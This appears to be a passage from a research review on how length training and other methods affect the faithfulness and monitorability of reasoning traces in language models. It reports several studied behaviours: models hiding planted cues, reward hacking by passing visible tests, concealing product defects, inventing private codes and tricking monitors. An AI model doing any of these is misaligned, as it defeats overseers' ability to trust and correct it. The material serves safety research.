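Here a_cot is the predictors' accuracy with the trace and a_no their accuracy without it. The denominator is the largest improvement possible. Before any length training, the predictors guessed Olmo's answers correctly 64.2% of the time without the trace and 77.9% with it. After L1 training with the 512-token target, the figures were 65.2% and 72.7%:

before: (0.779 − 0.642) ÷ (1 − 0.642) = 0.38

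after: (0.727 − 0.652) ÷ (1 − 0.652) = 0.22

The next table gives the NSG for every setting.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length pressure | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| GLP | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

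Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but shorter traces weren't always less faithful. GLP cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its NSG. For two of the three models, L1's longest target gave the lowest score in the column.

Eight of the 11 falls involve L1, which also lowered the models' math accuracy the most. Olmo's accuracy on a set of 500 problems dropped from 92% to between 67% and 71% after L1 training. ThinkPrune and GLP never lowered a model's accuracy on the same set by more than two points. Some of the loss of faithfulness may therefore come from a training method that worked badly on these models rather than from brevity itself.

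The researchers attribute most of the loss to inconsistent answers. If a model answers yes to the same question six times out of ten, even a perfect predictor can be right only 60% of the time, whatever the trace contains. They sampled ten answers to each question and found that changes in NSG correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in trace length (0.46).

Olmo's diabetes predictions are an example. Before training, the model predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. The traces still gave glucose as the main risk, but the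 answers no longer followed that reason reliably, even though the traces hadn't lost a calculation step or a disclosure. NSG on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

For Qwen3-4B with the two smaller L1 targets, inconsistency accounts for only about a quarter of the loss. Traces also became more misleading in cases where a small change in the question changed the model's answer. Even before length training, they made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate in those cases, and in 10 of the 15 settings the training lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points. In one such case, two patients differed only in genetic risk. Olmo's trace for the first patient, produced before length training, considered genetic risk and set it aside in favour of glucose. But the model changed its answer when that risk went from low to medium, so the trace had understated the influence of genetic risk.

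Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, also find that uncertain answers go with less faithful traces, although they measure faithfulness inside a single trace. They ask which earlier lines logically support a given line, then check whether the model's prediction of that line depends on anything else it has written. Suppose a trace says "the note says 408", then works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and answers 408. Say the model gives 408 a probability of 0.30 with none of these lines, 0.90 with the two products and 0.98 with all three lines:

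total dependence: ln(0.98 ÷ 0.30) = 1.18

dependence on the supporting lines: ln(0.90 ÷ 0.30) = 1.10

dependence on anything else: ln(0.98 ÷ 0.90) = 0.09

About 7% of the dependence is then unfaithful. Both predictions include the original prompt, so the measure can't detect a note that appears in the prompt but not in the trace. It tests how the written steps connect, but is poorly suited to testing disclosure.

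The same framework distinguishes efficiency from brevity. A trace is inefficient if the model's predictions depend heavily on lines that contribute nothing to the answer. A short trace can be inefficient in this sense, and a long one may contain a digression that barely affects the predictions. Token counts alone can't show which kind of text a length reward has removed.

### Whether short traces still reveal outside influences

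To measure monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted cues that shifted the models' answers and asked a monitor, built from DeepSeek V4 Flash, whether the trace showed the cue's influence. The results depended heavily on the cue.

The first kind of cue was the user's opinion, given in a short profile or through raw material such as emails and browsing history. For example, a model asked about clean-energy tax credits might learn the user's politics. No length-trained model scored more than 0.08 below its base model in g-mean², even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened by summarising the user's profile, with remarks such as "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". A model can keep a sentence this short while dropping most of its reasoning.

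The second kind of cue is much like the colleague's note on 17 × 24. The researchers added a sentence to 150 medical questions saying that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong answer. Most length-trained models lost 0.1 or less on this test. But with L1's 512-token target, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The failures took two forms. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among responses that gave the wrong answer named by the cue, the monitor judged that 40% of traces left out the cue, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreement with a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. The monitor's instructions treat a cue as undisclosed if it only confirms a finished argument, so part of the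 measured drop comes from a change in how the trace describes the cue's role. A less strict monitor would probably have detected these remarks.

These losses tended to be larger the more training had shortened a model's traces relative to their original length, with a correlation of 0.68. This makes sense if each model usually puts disclosures in particular places and heavy compression disrupts that pattern. Absolute length was a poor guide to the losses. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

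Relative compression can't be the whole explanation either. On a general-knowledge benchmark, GLP cut Olmo's average trace from 3,162 tokens to 590, while L1 with the 512-token target cut it only to 783. Yet only the L1 setting lost more than 0.2 on the medical cues. Traces may have had different lengths on the medical questions, but the kind of pressure to shorten them probably matters as well as the amount.

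A stable g-mean² can also hide a growing problem. Length training didn't make the models more sycophantic, but it made some of them easier to sway with medical cues. Telling Olmo that most doctors favour an answer raised the chance of that answer by about 25 percentage points before training and 39 points after GLP. If a monitor caught 80% of the affected answers both times, it would miss more of them after training:

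before: 0.2 × 25 = 5 in every 100 answers

after: 0.2 × 39 = about 8 in every 100 answers

### A length penalty that increased disclosure

Another experiment with similar models found that length pressure made them disclose hints more often. Luc Feron and a co-author (2026), in the LessWrong post *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 mathematics problems. Their reward penalises only correct answers for length:

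reward = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

z = (length − average length of correct attempts) ÷ standard deviation of those lengths

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a correct attempt gets a reward of 0.80 if its length is average, 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. A wrong answer gets 0.

The researchers then gave the models up to 5,000 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and looked only at cases where the hint had changed the answer. They counted a trace as disclosing the hint if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. Disclosure rose roughly in line with compression, down to traces about 15% of Qwen3-4B's original length.

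Under the strongest penalty, the shift to shorter responses did not explain about 59% of the increase in Qwen3-4B's disclosure rate. To account for the possibility that short responses were already more open before training, Feron and a co-author applied the original model's disclosure rate at each length to the trained model's mix of lengths. The trained model also admitted using the hint more often when asked afterwards. Nobody has yet explained why training on mathematics problems without hints should have this effect.

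The result contradicts Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), which reported that length pressure made traces less faithful. Feron and a co-author re-examined the same trained models. The original study had searched traces for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor", and a similar test for mentions nearly always reproduced its figures to within the margin of error. But when a language model judged whether the answer depended on the hint, disclosure rose with length pressure.

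The two scoring rules can easily move in opposite directions. Take 100 answers that a hint has changed:

| What the trace contains | Before length training | After length training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason | 30 | 40 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to reason independently | 40 | 15 |
| Never mentions the hint | 30 | 45 |

In this invented example, mentions fall from 70 to 55 while acknowledged reliance rises from 30 to 40, so both researchers could be correct. After training, a monitor that only needs a mention of the hint would do worse, and one that needs the model to admit relying on the hint would do better. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the rates considerably, so even studies that use the same sentence about a professor may not be comparable.

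Length pressure also changed how the models worked. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, the original Qwen3-4B recited every word and counted correctly 94% of the time. The length-trained model was correct 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. Checking a whole paragraph at once is a real increase in step size, but it is visible in the trace, so a monitor could see that the check was superficial. Asking the length-trained model to think step by step restored the original method.

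A code-editing task was harder to monitor. The model had to move one function out of a larger block of code and return the whole revised file. After length training, it often made the important change but stopped before copying out the rest. A judge that read the traces found no sign of the decision to stop early. The model had been cutting work that looked unimportant, since it completed the job when the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part also needed editing.

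### Which rewards work against readable reasoning

Length pressure falls between two kinds of training with better-known effects, because it penalises openness only to the extent that being open takes more words. The first kind rewards only correct answers and puts no direct pressure on the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' finding that faithfulness then improves at first and levels off. The second kind penalises what the trace reveals. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised traces that revealed reward hacking and found that the models kept exploiting flaws in the scoring but hid their intent.

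The same paper describes two studies that disagree about whether this matters. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. The models did learn to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple counter undercounts them. This reduces the penalty without removing any information, but the monitor must be able to read Chinese.

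In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing traces longer than a fixed threshold. ThinkPrune also uses a fixed limit, but it did little harm to monitorability in the larger experiment, so the form of the penalty doesn't explain why the results differ.

A more likely explanation is how far the limit falls below the length the reasoning needs. If a full account takes 300 tokens and the limit is 4,000, a model can give the monitor the full account. If the limit is 100, the model has to leave something out, and a disclosure is the easiest thing to drop because it rarely affects whether the answer is right. If so, a severe limit would reduce disclosure most on tasks that need a lot of written work. On an easy task, it might mostly remove rechecking. The studies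 don't vary limits and tasks in a way that tests this directly.

### Why the results disagree

The main findings on disclosure look less contradictory side by side.

| Study | Length pressure | Cue | What counts as disclosure | Effect on disclosure or monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Three methods | User's opinion | Trace says it will adapt to the cue | Little change |
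| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Three methods | Colleagues' or doctors' wrong answer | Trace treats the cue as a reason | Small loss, large under the smallest L1 target |
| Feron and the co-author | Penalty on long correct answers | Hint in a multiple-choice question | Trace treats the hint as a reason | Gain |
| Arora and Zanette | Penalty on long correct answers | Hint in a multiple-choice question | Trace contains certain keywords | Loss |

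The scoring rule explains why the last two rows disagree, because the same models moved in either direction depending on the rule. It can't explain why the second and third rows differ, since both were scored on whether the trace treats the cue as a reason. The degree of compression is a more likely explanation. On mathematics, the smallest L1 target left Qwen3-4B with about 8% of its original trace length, roughly half of what remained in Feron and the co-author's most compressed model. In their data, disclosure peaked at an intermediate trace length, and they suspect that further shortening could reverse the gain. GLP compressed Qwen3-4B about as much as their penalty did and also avoided a large loss on the medical cues.

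L1 also differs from the other methods because it trains a model to obey an instruction about its own trace. In the study of characters' voices, that kind of training made models reveal less even though nobody had asked them to hide anything, and L1 could have a similar side effect. But the same L1 version of Qwen3-4B lost little monitorability when prompted to use 3,000 tokens, so better control over the trace can't be enough by itself to cause a large loss. It may matter only when the model also has to be very brief.

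The kind of cue probably explains the difference between the first two rows. Taking a user's opinion into account can seem like ordinary helpfulness, so a model need not play it down. An exam question has a correct answer, and "most doctors say so" is a weak argument for it. A model that has learned to give good medical reasons may give one even when the cue determined its answer. But sycophancy isn't always easy to detect. OpenAI reports very low monitorability for its own models on a sycophancy test called Scruples, so the wording of the task must matter too.

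All these monitors and judges had help that a real one might lack. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' monitor, for example, was given the text of the planted cue and only had to check whether the trace acknowledged its influence. A monitor in ordinary use has to detect that influence among everything else in the prompt. Short traces could therefore hinder monitoring more in practice than these tests suggest, particularly where the cue appears only as a supporting remark.

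Some differences may be noise. In tests with planted cues, researchers have to estimate how much each cue changed the answers, often from a few dozen samples. Suppose a cue has no effect, but a model happens to pick the option it suggests 9 times in 30 with the cue and 7 times in 30 without it. The cue then seems to account for 2 of the 9 answers, or 22%, and a monitor that correctly flags none of them scores zero.

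Guan and colleagues found that this had produced an apparent drop in monitorability late in one of OpenAI's training runs, on a test of deliberate underperformance. The model had largely stopped underperforming, so the monitor had almost nothing left to detect. Their corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a cue has a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. Under this method, the late results no longer met the team's standard for reporting. Lewis-Lim and colleagues split their samples in the same way, which makes their medical result more credible than a simple count of cases would be.

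All the length-pressure experiments on hints share a weakness in their training data. They applied the pressure to mathematics problems without hints, so no reward depended on whether the model disclosed one. If a developer penalised length while training agents on real work, the prompts would be full of opinions, notes and restrictions that can affect what the model does, and each sentence acknowledging them would lower the reward. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing their models on long tasks with hidden objectives, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough to measure.

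## Can training restore the steps a monitor needs?

A developer whose model has become too terse could rewrite its training text to include more steps, or retrain the model to write more informative traces. The three views differ on how much this would help. If models inherit gaps from their training text, fuller text should close them. If what a model needs to write depends on its ability, a capable model may write the extra steps without using them. Instruction research gives a similar reason for doubt, because a person who has merged two steps into one can still write down both, but only by reconstructing them.

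### Expanding each step of a solution

CoT-Bridge trains a model to insert missing lines. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead uses extra queries to get more detail from the teacher. The method is meant for teachers that hide their full traces and show only an answer and a brief solution. The teacher first writes the brief solution as a numbered list. It then expands each step in a separate query, which includes the problem and the brief solution but none of the other expansions. The researchers join the expansions, discard solutions with unresolved contradictions, and fine-tune a student on the rest.

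The queries include a warning that the teacher's first answer may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the problem is √((x − 1)²) = 2 and the brief solution gives x = 3. A teacher that has to explain this answer may just substitute 3 and confirm that it works. If it has to derive the step from the equation and cover every case, it should be more likely to find x = −1 as well.

The table shows accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher.

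| Training text | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 70.9% | 49.6% |
| Teacher explains its answer | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Teacher explains all the steps in one reply | 75.3% | 55.4% |
| Teacher expands each step separately | 79.3% | 59.9% |

Separate expansion beat both simpler kinds of explanation in all 16 combinations of two teachers, two students and four benchmarks in mathematics and programming. It beat three published methods in 14 of the 16. It also requires more computation from the teacher and gives the teacher a chance to correct mistakes, so the added detail may explain only part of the gain.

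To see whether the explanations helped with individual steps, Yu and colleagues removed each step's conclusion from its explanation and asked a student to supply it. The largest average advantage over one-reply explanations was 0.31 bits, which is what a student would gain if its success rate rose from 50% to 62%:

log₂(0.62 ÷ 0.50) = 0.31

Splitting every step once more added almost nothing. Beyond some point, smaller steps apparently stop teaching the student anything new.

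These results all concern accuracy. Nobody seems to have given a monitor the traces of a student trained on expanded text. The student might write the extra lines only because its examples contained them and compute its answer another way, like the small transformer that learned multiplication from rows but computed in columns. The teacher also wrote its expansions after the fact, so they may not match how it found the brief solution. Expansion helps even less with disclosures, because the queries cover only the steps.

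### Rewarding traces that predict their own outputs

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, leave the text alone and train the model to write traces that reveal more about what it is going to do. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward compares how probable the model finds an output after its own trace with how probable it finds the same output, on average, after all the traces for that prompt:

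reward = [ln P(output after its own trace) − ln (average P(output) over all the traces)] ÷ length of output

Take the prompt with the colleague's wrong note and two attempts at it. One trace says it will go with the note, and the answer is 398. The other does the multiplication, and the answer is 408. Say the model gives each answer a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other one, and count each answer as one token. Each trace then earns:

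ln 0.9 − ln ((0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2) = 0.59

Now suppose both traces contain only "I'll work this out carefully", and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 after either trace. Each trace scores ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0, because neither helps predict which answer will follow.

The calculation needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model has no monitor to learn to evade. But the reward depends only on whether the trace predicts the output, even if the reason it gives is false. The doctored multiplication with 17 × 4 = 58 also makes 398 predictable, so it could receive the same 0.59 reward as the trace in which the model admits using the note.

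Training can raise the average score by improving good traces while bad ones stay bad. To prevent this, Anwar and colleagues cap the reward at the 75th percentile of the traces for each prompt. All traces above the cap receive the same reward, so the model can increase its reward only by improving the traces below it. A version without the cap scored lower in every comparison, for both the average trace and the worst one.

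The other addition limits how far the model can change what a trace means. Without it, a model could learn a private code, such as opening with "Okay" before answering 398 and "Well" before answering 408. The code would earn a high reward and tell a human reader nothing. The researchers therefore penalise changes in the outputs that follow a given trace, measured against the model as it was before this training. If the old model gave either answer half the time after "Well", and the new one gives 408 in 95% of cases, the change is:

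(0.95 − 0.5)² ÷ 0.5 + (0.05 − 0.5)² ÷ 0.5 = 0.81

This exceeds the stricter budget in their main experiment (0.5) but not the looser one (1). The limit discourages private codes but doesn't rule them out, and it leaves open which traces the model writes.

The reward estimates the *mutual information* between trace and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The same group proposed it in an earlier paper. There, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove that a trace can't help a monitor at all unless it shares information with the output, but that sharing information isn't enough. For example, a trace could settle the variable names in a program without giving any clue about whether the program cheats. What counts is the information about the behaviour in question, which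 sets a ceiling:

gain in the best monitor's accuracy ≤ √(2 × information about the behaviour that the trace adds to the prompt)

If the trace adds 0.02 *nats* (units of information based on natural logarithms), even a perfect monitor can gain at most 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less because it misreads the trace or misjudges the behaviour.

### How much came back after compression

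For their main test, Anwar and colleagues first made gpt-oss-120b terser. They rewarded correct answers to science questions and, when all eight attempts at a question were right, penalised the longer responses. Then they applied the reward for informative traces. A judge model graded the traces for legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scales of Emmons and colleagues. The table gives the geometric mean of the two grades, √(legibility × coverage), as the score, with the median trace length in tokens in brackets. GPQA-Diamond consists of hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects.

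| Benchmark | Original model | 100 steps of compression | 200 steps of compression | 200 steps, then training for informative traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 (881) | 3.617 (367) | 3.480 (261) | 3.657 (384) |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 (258) | 3.910 (115) | 3.872 (89) | 3.908 (119) |
| AIME | 3.869 (2,646) | 3.734 (1,583) | 3.628 (1,255) | 3.685 (1,637) |

On GPQA-Diamond, the later training recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the token savings. In round numbers:

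loss recovered: (3.657 − 3.480) ÷ (3.794 − 3.480) = 0.56

savings kept: (881 − 384) ÷ (881 − 261) = 0.80

It recovered 42.4% of the loss on MMLU-Pro but only 23.6% on AIME, where it kept 72.5% of the savings. Both kinds of training used science questions, so the result on mathematics may be weaker because the repair carries over poorly to other subjects.

The researchers draw a straight line between the original and the fully compressed model, and the retrained models generally lie above it. This is an easy standard to meet, because the model compressed for only 100 steps also lies above the line. At about the same trace length, the retrained model scored slightly higher than that half-compressed model on GPQA-Diamond, the same on MMLU-Pro and lower on AIME. A developer could therefore have got most of the benefit by compressing less. Retraining would be more useful for a model whose traces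 had lost information for some other reason.

Legibility and coverage don't register an undisclosed note, so this experiment concerns omitted steps and not omitted influences.

### Models that had learned to conceal

Two other experiments in the paper come closer to disclosure. In one, Qwen2.5 7B had learned to write programs that passed the tests it could see but failed a hidden test, and to keep this out of its trace. Anwar and colleagues then trained the model with only the new reward and a small reward for correct formatting.

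| Model | Programs that cheated | Correct programs | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward without the limit on meaning | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The version without the limit is somewhat easier to monitor as measured by g-mean² (about 0.44 compared with 0.36), but it wrote fewer than half as many correct programs and set off five times as many false alarms. Even with the limit, the monitor missed most of the remaining cheating.

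Cheating fell even though nothing in the reward favoured honest code. To find out why, the researchers gave the retrained model's traces to the old model and let it write the programs. The old model got 47.6% right, compared with 12.0% after its own traces and 48.2% when the retrained model wrote the programs. The training had mostly taught the model to write traces that led to honest code. Anwar and colleagues call this *replacement*, as opposed to *revelation*, in which a model goes on cheating but admits it. A developer would welcome replacement, but it makes the result less informative about whether this training reveals hidden motives.

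In the second experiment, the damage came from training text. Other researchers had written documents that teach a model to conceal product defects from a fictional company's customers, and documents describing a monitor that looks for such concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. After training on them, gpt-oss-120b denied known defects in 55.6% of cases, and a monitor reading its traces caught 39.5% of the denials. In a typical trace, the model argued that the answer should be no because the company had issued no public advisory.

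After training for informative traces, denials fell to 24.5% and the monitor caught 93.1% of them. Denial rates varied a lot between runs, but the rise in detection was consistent. In scenarios that produced denials both before and after this training, detection rose just as much, from 38.6% to 92.6%. This is good evidence that later training can undo a habit of concealment learned from text. That text described monitoring, though, rather than showing reasoning with missing steps.

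### Blocking the route around the trace

A model can also use a hint directly, by looking back at the prompt when it writes its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to close this route. They leave the reward unchanged and alter how the model learns from it, in four alternative ways:

- The *update mask* stops the answer's tokens from reading the prompt while the training algorithm computes an update, so only the trace can carry information to them.
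- The *gradient mask* lets the answer read the prompt as usual but doesn't strengthen that connection.
- *CoT gradient* lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope.

They tested all four changes on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learned to follow the guess but seldom wrote it in its trace. All four changes made the guess appear in traces much more often. But this measure counts any trace that contains the guessed number, so it would include a derivation doctored to end in that number.

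A stronger test changes the guess in either the prompt or the trace and measures how far each change moves the answer:

balance = (effect of changing the trace − effect of changing the prompt) ÷ (sum of the two effects)

If changing the trace has an effect of 0.6 and changing the prompt 0.2, the balance is +0.5. Ordinary training pushed the balance further and further below zero, meaning that the answer depended more and more on the prompt. With the two masks and CoT gradient, it stayed near or above zero. The added mentions therefore influenced the answer, although a balance near zero means that the prompt still had about as much influence as the trace.

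The team also trained larger Gemma 3 models to repair programs, with a reward for passing visible tests. All the models learned to cheat by listing the expected answers in a lookup table. Ordinary training and the gradient mask produced traces that described a genuine search for bugs. The other three changes usually produced traces that included the lookup table. A monitor could easily spot the table there, but could also spot it in the finished program, and the table doesn't explain why the model chose to cheat.

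The most relevant result for training data comes from Jia and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to new problems. Models trained with CoT gradient followed the hints about as often as models trained in the ordinary way. But traces from ordinary training acknowledged the hints less often as training went on, while with CoT gradient about 90% of the traces that followed a hint eventually at least reflected it. Changing how a model learns calculations can therefore affect what it discloses, even when the training data contains no examples of disclosure.

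### Writing for the reader

Rewarding traces for being readable may teach models to write them for appearance. OpenAI argues that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model that its trace is private and that it won't be punished for what it writes there. By contrast, developers train the model's answers to look helpful and harmless. If they also reward readable traces, the model may learn to polish its traces in the same way.

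Training can obfuscate a model's reasoning trace even if the reward doesn't depend on the trace. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its traces look safe too. Safe-looking traces also make safe outputs more likely, so training reinforces them. The paper proposes two remedies that improve both monitorability and performance compared with regular training.

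Anwar and colleagues can reply that they don't explicitly reward readability, and Jia and colleagues can reply that they don't change the reward at all. Readability was hardly a problem to begin with. When Anwar and colleagues, in the earlier paper, trained models to pass visible programming tests while satisfying a monitor, the traces scored a perfect 4.0 for legibility but only 1.7 for coverage. Adding the reward for informative traces raised coverage to 2.6 and left legibility almost unchanged, so the improvement was in the content.

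The researchers also tested whether models would game the reward by copying the answer into the trace. They trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions with different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when the prompt said that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when it fully described the reward and how to exploit it. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers argue that copying gains little, because the reward falls if other traces for the same prompt predict the same answer. But in the runs with the most copying, estimated mutual information was about a quarter higher and coverage was lower. Whether or not this counts as gaming, the model evidently changed how it wrote when told what the evaluator rewarded.

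In a harsher test, models with three billion parameters had to solve simple equations while convincing a monitor, which saw only the trace, that they would get them wrong. Without the reward for informative traces, the models did some steps without writing them down and still solved almost 60% of the equations. The researchers then added the reward in five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it wrote more steps but sometimes included mistakes that it ignored in its answer. In the fifth, it developed a code that the monitor couldn't read. This run had the highest mutual information, though the model became much worse at solving equations. The later paper's limit on meaning addresses this weakness, but nobody has tested it on these equations.

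Another warning sign is a model's control over its trace, which rose in the study of characters' voices. The length-adjusted rate at which gpt-oss-120b followed instructions about its trace rose from 3.2% before compression to 6.1% after. Anwar and colleagues found that training for informative traces then left the rate between 6.0% and 7.0%, so it didn't reverse the increase or add much to it.

They also checked whether the restored text affects the answer. They stopped each trace at several points, let the model finish from there many times, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. The share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9% in the compressed model, which could be chance. On ethical questions with a cue in the prompt, training gpt-oss-20b raised the share from 24% to 32%. But the traces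 grew from 35 sentences to 78, and the proportion of passages with this effect fell from 8.6% to 5.9%. Much of the added text apparently made no difference to the answer.

A trace can help a monitor even if the model doesn't rely on it much. Xiong and colleagues found that more monitorable models often attended less to the trace while writing the answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the finding suggests that a rise in monitorability alone doesn't show that the steps influenced the answer.

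The doctored multiplication remains the hardest case for both methods. It earns the reward for informative traces, and it can also pass the test of changing the prompt, because once the trace contains "17 × 4 = 58", the model may well answer 398 whatever the note contains. Both methods tie the answer more closely to the trace, but neither directly checks whether the trace accurately reports what influenced it. Researchers can look for this problem only with tests in which they know the real influence on the trace.

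### What the extra information costs

One drawback is longer traces, as with the smaller models that OpenAI ran at higher effort. Training the uncompressed gpt-oss-120b for informative traces raised its GPQA-Diamond score by 0.05 on a four-point scale, from 3.794 to 3.844, and lengthened its median trace by 44%, from 881 tokens to 1,269. The score was already near the top of the scale, so the same training would probably improve the score more for the same added length in a model whose traces leave more out.

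Accuracy suffered little. The table compares gpt-oss-120b's accuracy at each stage.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, trained for informative traces | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Compressed for 200 steps | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Compressed, then trained for informative traces | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

Compression lowered accuracy far more than the later training raised it. In the earlier paper's programming tests, too strong a reward also lowered the share of correct programs, and one small model collapsed into very simple traces with degenerate outputs.

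CoT gradient matched ordinary training on mathematics problems without hints. The two masks are harder to use because the extra computing resources they need grow with the square of the text's length. Jia and colleagues couldn't run either mask on the longer mathematics problems. Stepwise-Querying needs an extra teacher query for every step, but only while the developer is preparing the training data. Yu and colleagues don't report how much longer their students' traces became, which would determine the computing resources needed in everyday use.

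*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to stop its forward pass early on easy tokens. The model would then have less room for silent computation and would need to write down more of its reasoning.
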